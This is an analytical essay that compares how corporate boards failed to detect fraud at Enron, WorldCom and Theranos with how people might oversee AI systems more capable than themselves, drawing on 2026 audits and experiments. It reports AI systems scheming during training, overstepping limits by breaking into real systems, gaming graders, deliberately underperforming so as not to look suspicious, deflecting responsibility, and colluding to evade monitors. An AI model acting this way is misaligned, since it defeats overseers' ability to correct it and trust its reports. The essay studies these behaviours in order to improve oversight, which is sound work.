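Hotlines seem to help with ordinary fraud. In the ACFE survey, organizations with formal reporting channels had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without. Organizations that set up hotlines may also have better controls generally, which could explain part of the difference. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined hotline records from more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.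 This suggests that directors should be more concerned when a hotline receives few reports than when it receives many.

The ban on retaliation worked badly at first. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that in the ban's first three years, government investigators sided with employees in only 3.6 percent of the cases they decided, and administrative judges in 6.5 percent. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection had led more employees to expose fraud, although their data ended in 2004. In 2024 the Supreme Court made these cases somewhat easier to win by ruling unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee does not have to prove the employer intended to retaliate.

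There is better evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Health care companies did not face a larger share of frivolous suits, which are the usual objection to rewards. The comparison includes only 27 cases exposed by employees, but the difference remained after accounting for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was.

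In a summary under the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) argued for extending whistleblower rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress created a similar program in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which entitles whistleblowers to 10 to 30 percent of SEC penalties that exceed $1 million. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly subject to such rewards with companies already subject to similar state laws, and estimated that the new program reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent.

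As a private company, Theranos did not have to set up a whistleblower hotline. A hotline might have made little difference, since a director had already heard the complaint at dinner.

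## Does the comparison hold for AI systems far more capable than their overseers?

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) uses an analogy to explain why people might struggle to control AI systems more capable than themselves. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to advise her. She must hire someone to run the company and manage her life, and she can judge applicants only by an interview or work trial she designs herself. The child stands for the people training an AI system, and the applicants stand for the different systems that training could produce.

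Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compares people overseeing more capable AI systems to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run her company. Cotra divides the applicants into Saints, who want to help the child, Sycophants, who do whatever pleases her now, and Schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. The child could ask them to explain their plans, but she cannot tell a good plan from one that merely sounds good. If she picks the applicant who makes the decisions she would make, the company will be run with an eight-year-old's judgment. She could also let several applicants run it for a while and keep the one with the best results, but Sycophants and Schemers would make sure their results looked good. Theranos's directors relied heavily on Holmes's explanations, and Enron's directors relied heavily on years of rising earnings.

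In Cotra's account, training could produce a Schemer without anyone intending it, because developers reward a system for good behavior but usually cannot see why it behaves well. For example, a system trained to design drugs may come to want knowledge of chemistry for its own sake, because early in training, learning more chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs. Later, it may become able to recognize that it is in training and that its developers would change this goal if they noticed it. It would then behave exactly as they wish until they could no longer control it.

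### The argument and its premises

No child has ever been in this position, but directors have been in a milder version of it. The argument from their experience to AI runs as follows:

1. Executives misled directors who had full legal authority over them, although the executives were better informed than the directors and not vastly more able.
2. The more capable a deceiver is compared with the overseer, the harder the deception is to detect.
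3. Some future AI systems will exceed their overseers by much more than those executives exceeded their directors.

If all three are true, people overseeing such systems should expect to do worse than the boards did. That conclusion also depends on the systems having some reason to deceive.

The first premise is true of Enron, WorldCom and Theranos, but those companies are well known because their boards failed. They show that authority is not enough to prevent deception, but they don't show that overseers are usually deceived. Many of the directors' failures also had little to do with ability. For example, Enron's directors did not need to be cleverer than Fastow to ask for LJM2's offering memorandum.

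Clumsiness helped to expose these frauds, which gives some support to the premise that more capable deceivers are harder to catch. WorldCom's false entries were large round numbers, and its controller admitted that he had nothing to justify them. Theranos's device reported a prostate protein in women. A more capable deceiver might have avoided these mistakes. But once Gene Morse, one of WorldCom's internal auditors, had access to the ledger, he quickly found a false entry, and the intelligence of Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, no longer mattered. A more capable executive does not necessarily leave a board with less information. With AI systems, however, the gap in competence grows as the system becomes more capable, so its overseers could have every record of its work and still be unable to judge it. Theranos is the closest of the three cases to this, although its directors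 could have hired a pathologist.

It is much less clear whether AI systems would have a reason to deceive than it was with Ebbers. A fall in the share price would have ruined him, and anyone who knew about his loans could see that. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the rewards used in training to a contract that cannot cover every situation, and treats a system's aims as uncertain even to its designers. According to Cotra, optimists expect many advanced systems to have no long-term goals, or expect honesty to be the easiest thing for them to learn, while pessimists think that pursuing long-term goals is a natural way to do well on hard tasks. Cotra leaned toward the pessimists but called her view fairly unstable. If the optimists are right, people overseeing a far more capable system would still be unable to spot its mistakes, but the system would have no reason to deceive them.

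### Hanson: smarter agents need not be worse

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged the second premise. Economists call someone who hires help a principal and the person hired an agent. An agent who knows or does things the principal cannot see may earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and the excess is called an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what she wanted.

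*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems became very good at pursuing whatever people could measure, at the expense of what people wanted. Investors, for example, would have advisers who manipulated them into thinking their money was doing good. Some systems would also seek influence for themselves, and people would gradually lose control.

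Hanson thought it more plausible that losses would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work done. If an agent does $100 worth of work and the employer loses $10 of it because she cannot supervise perfectly, she keeps $90. If an agent ten times as productive does $1,000 worth of work and she loses $100 of it, she keeps $900, so she is much better off despite the larger loss.

Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage. Hanson's list included hidden information and actions, results that depend heavily on luck, impatience, fear of risk, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. It did not include intelligence. In the standard models, agents reason perfectly and the predicted losses are usually modest. Hanson doubted that a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, would be worse off with cleverer advisers, and he put the burden of argument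 on anyone who thought AI was different.

Edward V was twelve when he inherited the English throne in April 1483, and his uncle and protector, Richard, took it from him that June. But advisers and relatives have also overthrown many adult rulers, so the example is weak evidence unless children lost their thrones more often. Christiano answered that the child might have no real choice. If neighboring rulers acquire much cleverer advisers, the child has to rely more on his own advisers to keep up, whether or not they are loyal.

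Hanson's scaling argument also concerns typical losses, and Enron's shareholders did not suffer a typical loss. Suppose 99 of 100 companies each gain $10 million by trusting a talented executive, and the other loses $2 billion. The average result is a loss of about $10 million per company, even though 99 of them gained. Bankruptcy at least limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. People worried about advanced AI often fear harm with no such limit.

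Some of the factors on Hanson's own list make AI harder to oversee. Much of what happens inside a system is hard for anyone to interpret, and copies of one system might coordinate very easily. Someone could accept that intelligence by itself does no harm and still expect AI systems to be unusually difficult agents.

### Carlier and Davidson: the case economists rarely studied

A year later, Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked whether the economic research supported Hanson. They searched widely, consulted contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. One of the theorists, Takuro Yamashita, explained that most questions in the field did not need such a model. Economists have more often studied the reverse, such as a sophisticated company exploiting a customer's mistakes.

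This weakens Hanson's argument considerably. He was right that economists had not found smarter agents to be worse, but hardly anyone had looked at agents much smarter than their employers. Hanson has said that some models with less rational employers exist and do not show huge extra losses, but two papers would offer little reassurance, especially since Carlier and Davidson found that results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

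Nearly all the models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do. Another economist, Daniel Garrett, gave the example of an employer who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide. She expects it to capture and store the gas. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that also removes the gas but indirectly kills everyone, she has unknowingly offered a reward for killing everyone. Garrett thought economists might neglect such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions. He did not think their work showed that such outcomes could not happen.

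Hanson replied that real employers must often be unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have needed to model this unawareness if it mattered much. It mattered a great deal at WorldCom, where the directors apparently never considered that the finance staff could record billions of dollars of fees as equipment, and the company did not survive the fraud.

Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson had misread Christiano, who told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, as human agents do, and together become rich and influential. The serious harm would come later, if they used that influence against people. Christiano compared this with the rise of China, which he thought made Americans richer in absolute terms unless it led to conflict. Economic models can estimate how much an agent earns, but they are little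 help in predicting how it will use the money.

Another objection came from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, who said the models assume courts can enforce contracts, but courts might be unable to enforce them against very powerful AI systems. Carlier and Davidson answered that people would promptly stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. People could do this only if they found out in time. WorldCom's investors, for example, would have sold their shares promptly if they had known about the accounting fraud.

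Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research provided little evidence for or against these risks. The second premise therefore has some support from the way the frauds came to light, but little from economics. Later writers have applied the same framework to existing AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics and law of agency, and a 2025 version of the article identifies information, authority, loyalty and delegation to further agents as the lasting problems. Hanson also argued in 2019 that it was too early to work on any of this because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. That argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

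### What a board could never do to an executive

People overseeing an AI system can copy it, give the copy the same task with one fact changed, and compare the answers. Enron's directors could not run a test like this to see how Fastow would have judged the LJM deals if he had no stake in them. Overseers of an AI system can also repeat a task many times. If a system cheats in 1 percent of runs, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will cheat at least once in 300 runs, although someone still has to recognize the cheating.

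Overseers can also set tasks whose answers they already know, as Erika Cheung did with samples of known concentration at Theranos, or compare a system's work with an independent source, as in the side-by-side blood test that Mattis proposed. A system that can tell when it is being tested could defeat these checks. Theranos did something similar when it tested outside samples on commercial machines but patients' blood on the Edison. Such checks also cover only questions people can already answer. The optimists Cotra describes hope that a system rewarded for honesty on those questions will stay honest on harder ones, but the checks cannot establish that it will.

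Developers can record and study everything that happens inside an AI system, whereas no board could observe Sullivan's thoughts. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that seeing a system's internal states would not guarantee a reliable judgment of its intentions. Still, even partly interpreting those states would provide evidence that does not depend on the system's own reports, while the directors had very few sources of evidence independent of what executives told them.

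Developers can retrain a system that misbehaves, whereas Theranos's directors in 2008 had to choose between dismissing Holmes and accepting her promise to change. Retraining might produce a real change, but Cotra warned that it might also teach a system to hide its misbehavior better. One reader of her post suggested watching for bad tendencies early in training, when a system is still too weak to conceal them.

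### Checks that may be weaker or missing

Executives who commit fraud risk prison, and AI systems do not. This difference might matter less than it first seems, because the risk did not stop Sullivan or Fastow. But the prospect of a long sentence gave both men a reason to cooperate with prosecutors. Pay is the other standard way to influence an executive, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it does not work on an artificial agent. That leaves monitoring the agent and restricting what it may do. Giving the agent more freedom reduces how much the overseer has to review, but it also lets more go wrong.

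The loss of employees with troubled consciences could be more serious. Sullivan needed dozens of people to make, record and explain his false entries, and by early 2002 some of them were refusing. An AI system that did the work of the whole finance department would need no accomplices. Developers could use other AI systems to monitor it, and the optimists Cotra describes would reward those systems for reporting misconduct. The pessimists reply that Schemers are not motivated by the reward and might do better by cooperating with one another. Using copies of the same system makes this worse, because they are likely to share its faults and so provide less independent evidence than one would expect from their number.

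Outsiders exposed much of what went wrong at Enron and Theranos. They could also expose problems in AI systems that companies sell to the public, but would have more trouble with a system that a developer used only internally. Competition might also help. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers are to train, which could limit what any one system can extract. But a customer who cannot judge the work will choose the system that looks best, just as Wall Street preferred WorldCom to its honest rivals because it looked better.

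People overseeing AI would presumably start with the power to switch it off, which is more power than Theranos's directors had over Holmes. But WorldCom's directors had legal power, and it helped them little. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction between formal and real authority to AI. Real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. If an AI system writes the list of options and describes the advantages of each, the managers who sign off may decide very little.

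### When checking is easier than producing

A wide gap in ability matters much less if the overseer can check an answer without being able to produce it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code with no explanatory paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two leading organizations in the field endorsed it the next day, although nobody could have read it all in that time.

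They could do so because the code was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier for proofs written by AI:

- **The right statement.** Lean checks reasoning, so a perfect proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Alpöge's proof used a version of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library, which people had written as part of a project described by Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
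- **A complete run.** Dozens of people ran the whole proof on their own machines and obtained identical files.
- **No substitutions.** Two separate tools confirmed that nobody had quietly changed a definition or added an assumption somewhere in the code.
- **Independent checkers.** Lean itself has had errors, so people gave the proof to programs that others had written separately. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept it, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

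With the Riemann hypothesis, other people had fixed both the question and the method of checking in advance, so the result would have been just as trustworthy if Claude had been far better at mathematics than everyone involved. The boards had no such safeguard. Causey drew up the list of LJM deals that Enron's directors reviewed, and Kovacevich let Holmes answer his question in terms she chose.

Most work cannot meet those conditions, because nobody can write down precisely what a good business plan or a safe drug is. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao about a cancer treatment designed by AI. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how it was found. Many patients would reasonably take it, but much of their reason to trust it would come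 from the trial, since a certificate covers only what someone thought to specify.

Ordinary office work is harder to check than a formal proof. Karen Feigh, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, points out that people usually know when they have finished making something, but not when they have checked enough. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her as saying that they "do not know whether an error exists" or "where it might be". At WorldCom, finding one false entry took minutes, but confirming that there were no others would have taken far longer.

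Checking something is sometimes much harder than producing it. It is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the answer takes more work, and with numbers hundreds of digits long it becomes practically impossible. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2011) shows that a seller of mortgage investments could exploit the same kind of imbalance.

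Suppose a bank groups loans into pools of 100, and each loan has an even chance of default. It sells an investment in each pool that pays out unless more than 65 loans default. If the bank doesn't rig the pool, the investment fails about once in 1,000 times. But the bank secretly knows that certain types of loan will always default. If it puts 30 of these into a pool, the chance of failure rises to about 45 percent. It can do this to some pools and leave the rest alone.

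The buyer can see which types of loan are in each pool, but not which types are bad. To detect the trick, she must find a set of types that appear together suspiciously often in some of the pools. With only 100 types, there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose 20 of them. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no practical shortcut exists for large cases. In some versions of the model, the buyer cannot prove tampering even after losing her money, and her losses can exceed the total value of the bad loans.

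Arora and colleagues were writing about buyers and sellers, not employers or AI, but their model comes close to the kind of evidence Hanson wanted. A realistic buyer loses heavily, although one with unlimited computing power would catch the seller. The seller does not need to be smarter than the buyer. He only needs to know which loans are bad and decide how to arrange them. An overseer therefore has more to fear than greater intelligence on the other side, and hiring an equally intelligent adviser would not solve the problem.

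Buyers can best protect themselves by insisting on a different product. Arora and colleagues showed that, in a simple version of their model, sellers could design the investments so that tampering would not work. People overseeing AI could similarly accept only work in a form they can check, as mathematicians did with Lean. They would have to give up any work the system could not put in that form, which might include much of the strategic advice and research they wanted from it.

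## What experiments and audits of AI systems show about each lesson

Much of what people want from AI will never be as easy to check as a Lean proof, so it will need other kinds of oversight. The frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos suggest five methods: letting outside checkers see everything, making one person responsible for a review, distrusting figures that managers know the board is watching, going back to the original records, and giving insiders a way to speak up. Researchers have tried versions of most of these on AI systems. Nearly all the results date from 2026, and many concern Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic also ran or supported some of the studies.

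### What outside checkers learn from access

Anthropic publishes reports on the harm its models might do. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals partly with misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that severe misalignment the company does not know about is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm from misalignment it does know about. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received a fuller internal version.

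In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

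This supports the lesson, although METR's access was narrow. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. It was closer to Enron's directors reading Causey's lists of deals than to Gene Morse searching WorldCom's ledger. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers said they had not changed any conclusion.

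The public and internal versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

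METR later had much more access to Anthropic. Between mid-August and late October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

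Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR much as Enron's shareholders trusted Andersen. Access to the evidence narrowed METR's information gap, but METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

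An outsider's request for records can be useful even before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling records for METR.

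An evaluator can also test a model directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so the result does not indicate how often customers would see such behavior. But the institute did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of the model's behavior. Theranos's directors, by contrast, never arranged the comparison that Mattis had proposed.

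These findings do not show that access would be enough with a far more capable system, since METR's reassurance rested mainly on the models' limits. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the analogy of the eight-year-old heir, doubts that AI evaluators have much to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them.

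METR had raised a related problem in March 2026 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered an earlier model. Its main disagreement was that a model may notice it is being tested, which would weaken any conclusion drawn from its good behavior. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Enron paid Andersen $52 million for 2000. METR says Anthropic did not pay it for its eleven weeks there but gave it free use of the company's models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. The simplest form of Coffee's worry about auditors who depend on their clients' fees therefore does not apply to METR.

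The developers still choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organizations. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers receive Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Andersen would have benefited from a similar right when WorldCom's managers refused to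 give it the ledger.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

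Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The loss of the veto addresses part of the complaint, but not the point about social ties, which resembles Gordon's account of Enron's directors. A ban on holding equity would not cover friendships. However, METR has published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is better evidence of independence than a formal rule.

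Other developers have accepted outside evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. An audit was voluntary for Theranos, and Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI also acted voluntarily, which makes the arrangement easier to cut back.

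### Making one reviewer responsible

Several officers reviewed parts of Enron's LJM deals, but none judged whether a deal as a whole was fair. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another.

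One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

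The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the most capable one, Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Spending less on treatment isn't necessarily wrong when the goals conflict, but the same model produced a very different tradeoff when it worked alone.

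To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these three things less often and were more likely to leave a problem to someone else or explain it away. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that advantage remains after adjusting for the three behaviors.

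| Arrangement | Advantage over the team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once the comparison accounts for testing, noticing and fixing. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. The group chat's advantage may have been due to chance.

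The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The researchers also tried telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, telling programmers to take their concerns to the manager, and giving each programmer a designated reviewer with instructions to look for safety problems, but none of these other approaches reliably helped.

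The lesson is limited because the designated reviewers in the experiment failed. Enron also had reviewers in that sense, since its approval sheets named Causey and Buy. A lead who was responsible for the whole result and could change it did help in the experiment. But results with a lead were still uneven for two of the five models, and only combining a lead with a specification was reliable.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The teams also built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The combination of lead and specification again helped most, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. The safety goal was impossible even on its own, because the program had to recommend 50 of 90 articles with at most two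 false ones, and half of the 90 were false. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought one older model's team above the single agent's ethics score.

The model that labeled the transcripts was given each run's outcome beforehand. It was instructed not to reason backward from the outcome and to quote evidence for every label. A similar warning barely reduced hindsight bias among the students judging the drawbridge flood, though a model may respond differently.

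The researchers had the correct answers for the patients and the articles, so they could measure every failure on those tasks exactly. The same model showed a gap of 59 points on one task and 3 on another, so the results also give little basis for predicting what a more capable model would do.

### Figures that please the grader

WorldCom's managers kept reported line costs at about 42 percent of revenue while the true figure rose above 50 percent. AI training can produce similar behavior without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from a grader, often an automated program. A model that has learned to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that has learned to get high scores, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

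In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and trained a copy of each on a large set of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

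| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's effect grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In the right-hand column, OpenAI's leaders were the ones who wanted the task finished, and the late version was usually honest even though that went against its developers' supposed wishes. Someone who saw only that column might have thought the model was honest.

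The late version may simply have become more impressionable, so the researchers also taught it harmless preferences, such as which style of quotation mark to use in a program. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and developers. The method also correctly identified the party a model had been trained to please.

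This evidence strongly supports the lesson, with some limits. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages are not estimates for the product customers used. The trend also varied between tasks, and some models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly. The researchers did not need to be more capable than o3 to recognize a broken promise, but judging whether a drug design was good or only looked good to the grader would be much harder.

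Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation that is closer to WorldCom. A Claude Mythos model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". WorldCom's steady ratio likewise reassured its auditors because nothing about it stood out.

An overseer can respond by varying what the model believes about the grader, as this experiment did, or by checking results that the model does not expect anyone to grade. WorldCom's board could have checked one such result, the accurate capital spending report that circulated among employees below Sullivan.

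### Going back to the records

Andersen never gained access to WorldCom's ledger. AI developers have their models' records, but there are far too many for people to read. After missing one of four security incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

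At one minute per transcript and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI to review them. It used a model from the family it was investigating. If Claude tends to excuse a certain kind of behavior, it may also excuse that behavior when reviewing transcripts. WorldCom's audit committee had better evidence from KPMG, which had no part in the original accounts.

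Records may also show what a model did more clearly than why it did it. In all four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. The transcripts establish that Claude got into those systems, but readers still have to decide whether it believed they were real.

Models do not always write down their reasons either. In the tests of o3, the two versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Developers can also examine the patterns of numbers inside a model as it works. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Suppressing the internal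 pattern for the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behavior and lowered its training score, which suggests that the pattern was influencing what the model did.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, nevertheless wrote in December 2026 that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, although some already supported the company's monitors. The team had found it difficult to explain fully how a model works. Without a full explanation, an overseer who finds nothing suspicious cannot be confident that they haven't missed something.

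Audits seem able to catch obvious cases. According to a January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's pre-release checks could catch a model it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. Fastow and Sullivan hid what they did, so the test is little evidence of whether audits can catch the kind of deception that the boards missed.

These results support looking at the records, but suggest that access alone may not be enough. Some of the models could break into real computer systems, which most of their overseers probably could not do. Even so, people could recognize the break-ins once they found them. Nobody has yet tested whether records would help much if the overseers could not recognize the misconduct in them.

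### Whether AI systems report misconduct

Employees exposed some of these frauds at considerable risk to themselves. An AI agent has no job or visa to lose, so it might speak up more readily than Sanjeev Sethi did at WorldCom, but it might also have no inclination to do so.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two tests of whether AI agents report wrongdoing. SnitchBench gives agents evidence of great harm and measures how often they contact the authorities or the press. WhistleBench also counts unauthorized written reports, and it varies the task's difficulty and moral framing and the agent's instructions and tools. The results show that AI agents sometimes report wrongdoing. But an agent that reacts to a file of damning evidence may not report another AI system it works with, especially if it sees only part of what that system does, like the many WorldCom accountants who saw only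 a few odd entries.

In teams, agents that noticed their program would harm patients were often less likely to fix it than a single agent was, and some deflected responsibility to a colleague. This is only indirect evidence about whether agents would report deliberate misconduct, because they did not witness any. But an agent that ignores a danger outside its own part of the work seems unlikely to report it.

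AI systems may be more useful when someone tells them to look for problems. Claude was assigned to search the 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic's August report has about two pages on Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment. An AI reviewer would also need a way to report to someone with the power to act, as Cynthia Cooper had at WorldCom.

Voluntary reports would also produce false accusations. Suppose agents keep the accounts of 1,000 companies, 10 of which are fraudulent, and report 80 percent of the frauds and 2 percent of the honest companies. They would make 8 correct reports and about 20 false ones. An audit committee could investigate all 28, but a report to a newspaper or a prosecutor might damage an honest company before anyone had checked it.

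The lesson about insiders remains largely untested for AI. Test designers can decide in advance what the wrongdoing is and make the evidence plain. But staff at a real company might receive a report from one AI system about another, both far more capable than they are, and have no good way to tell which one to believe.
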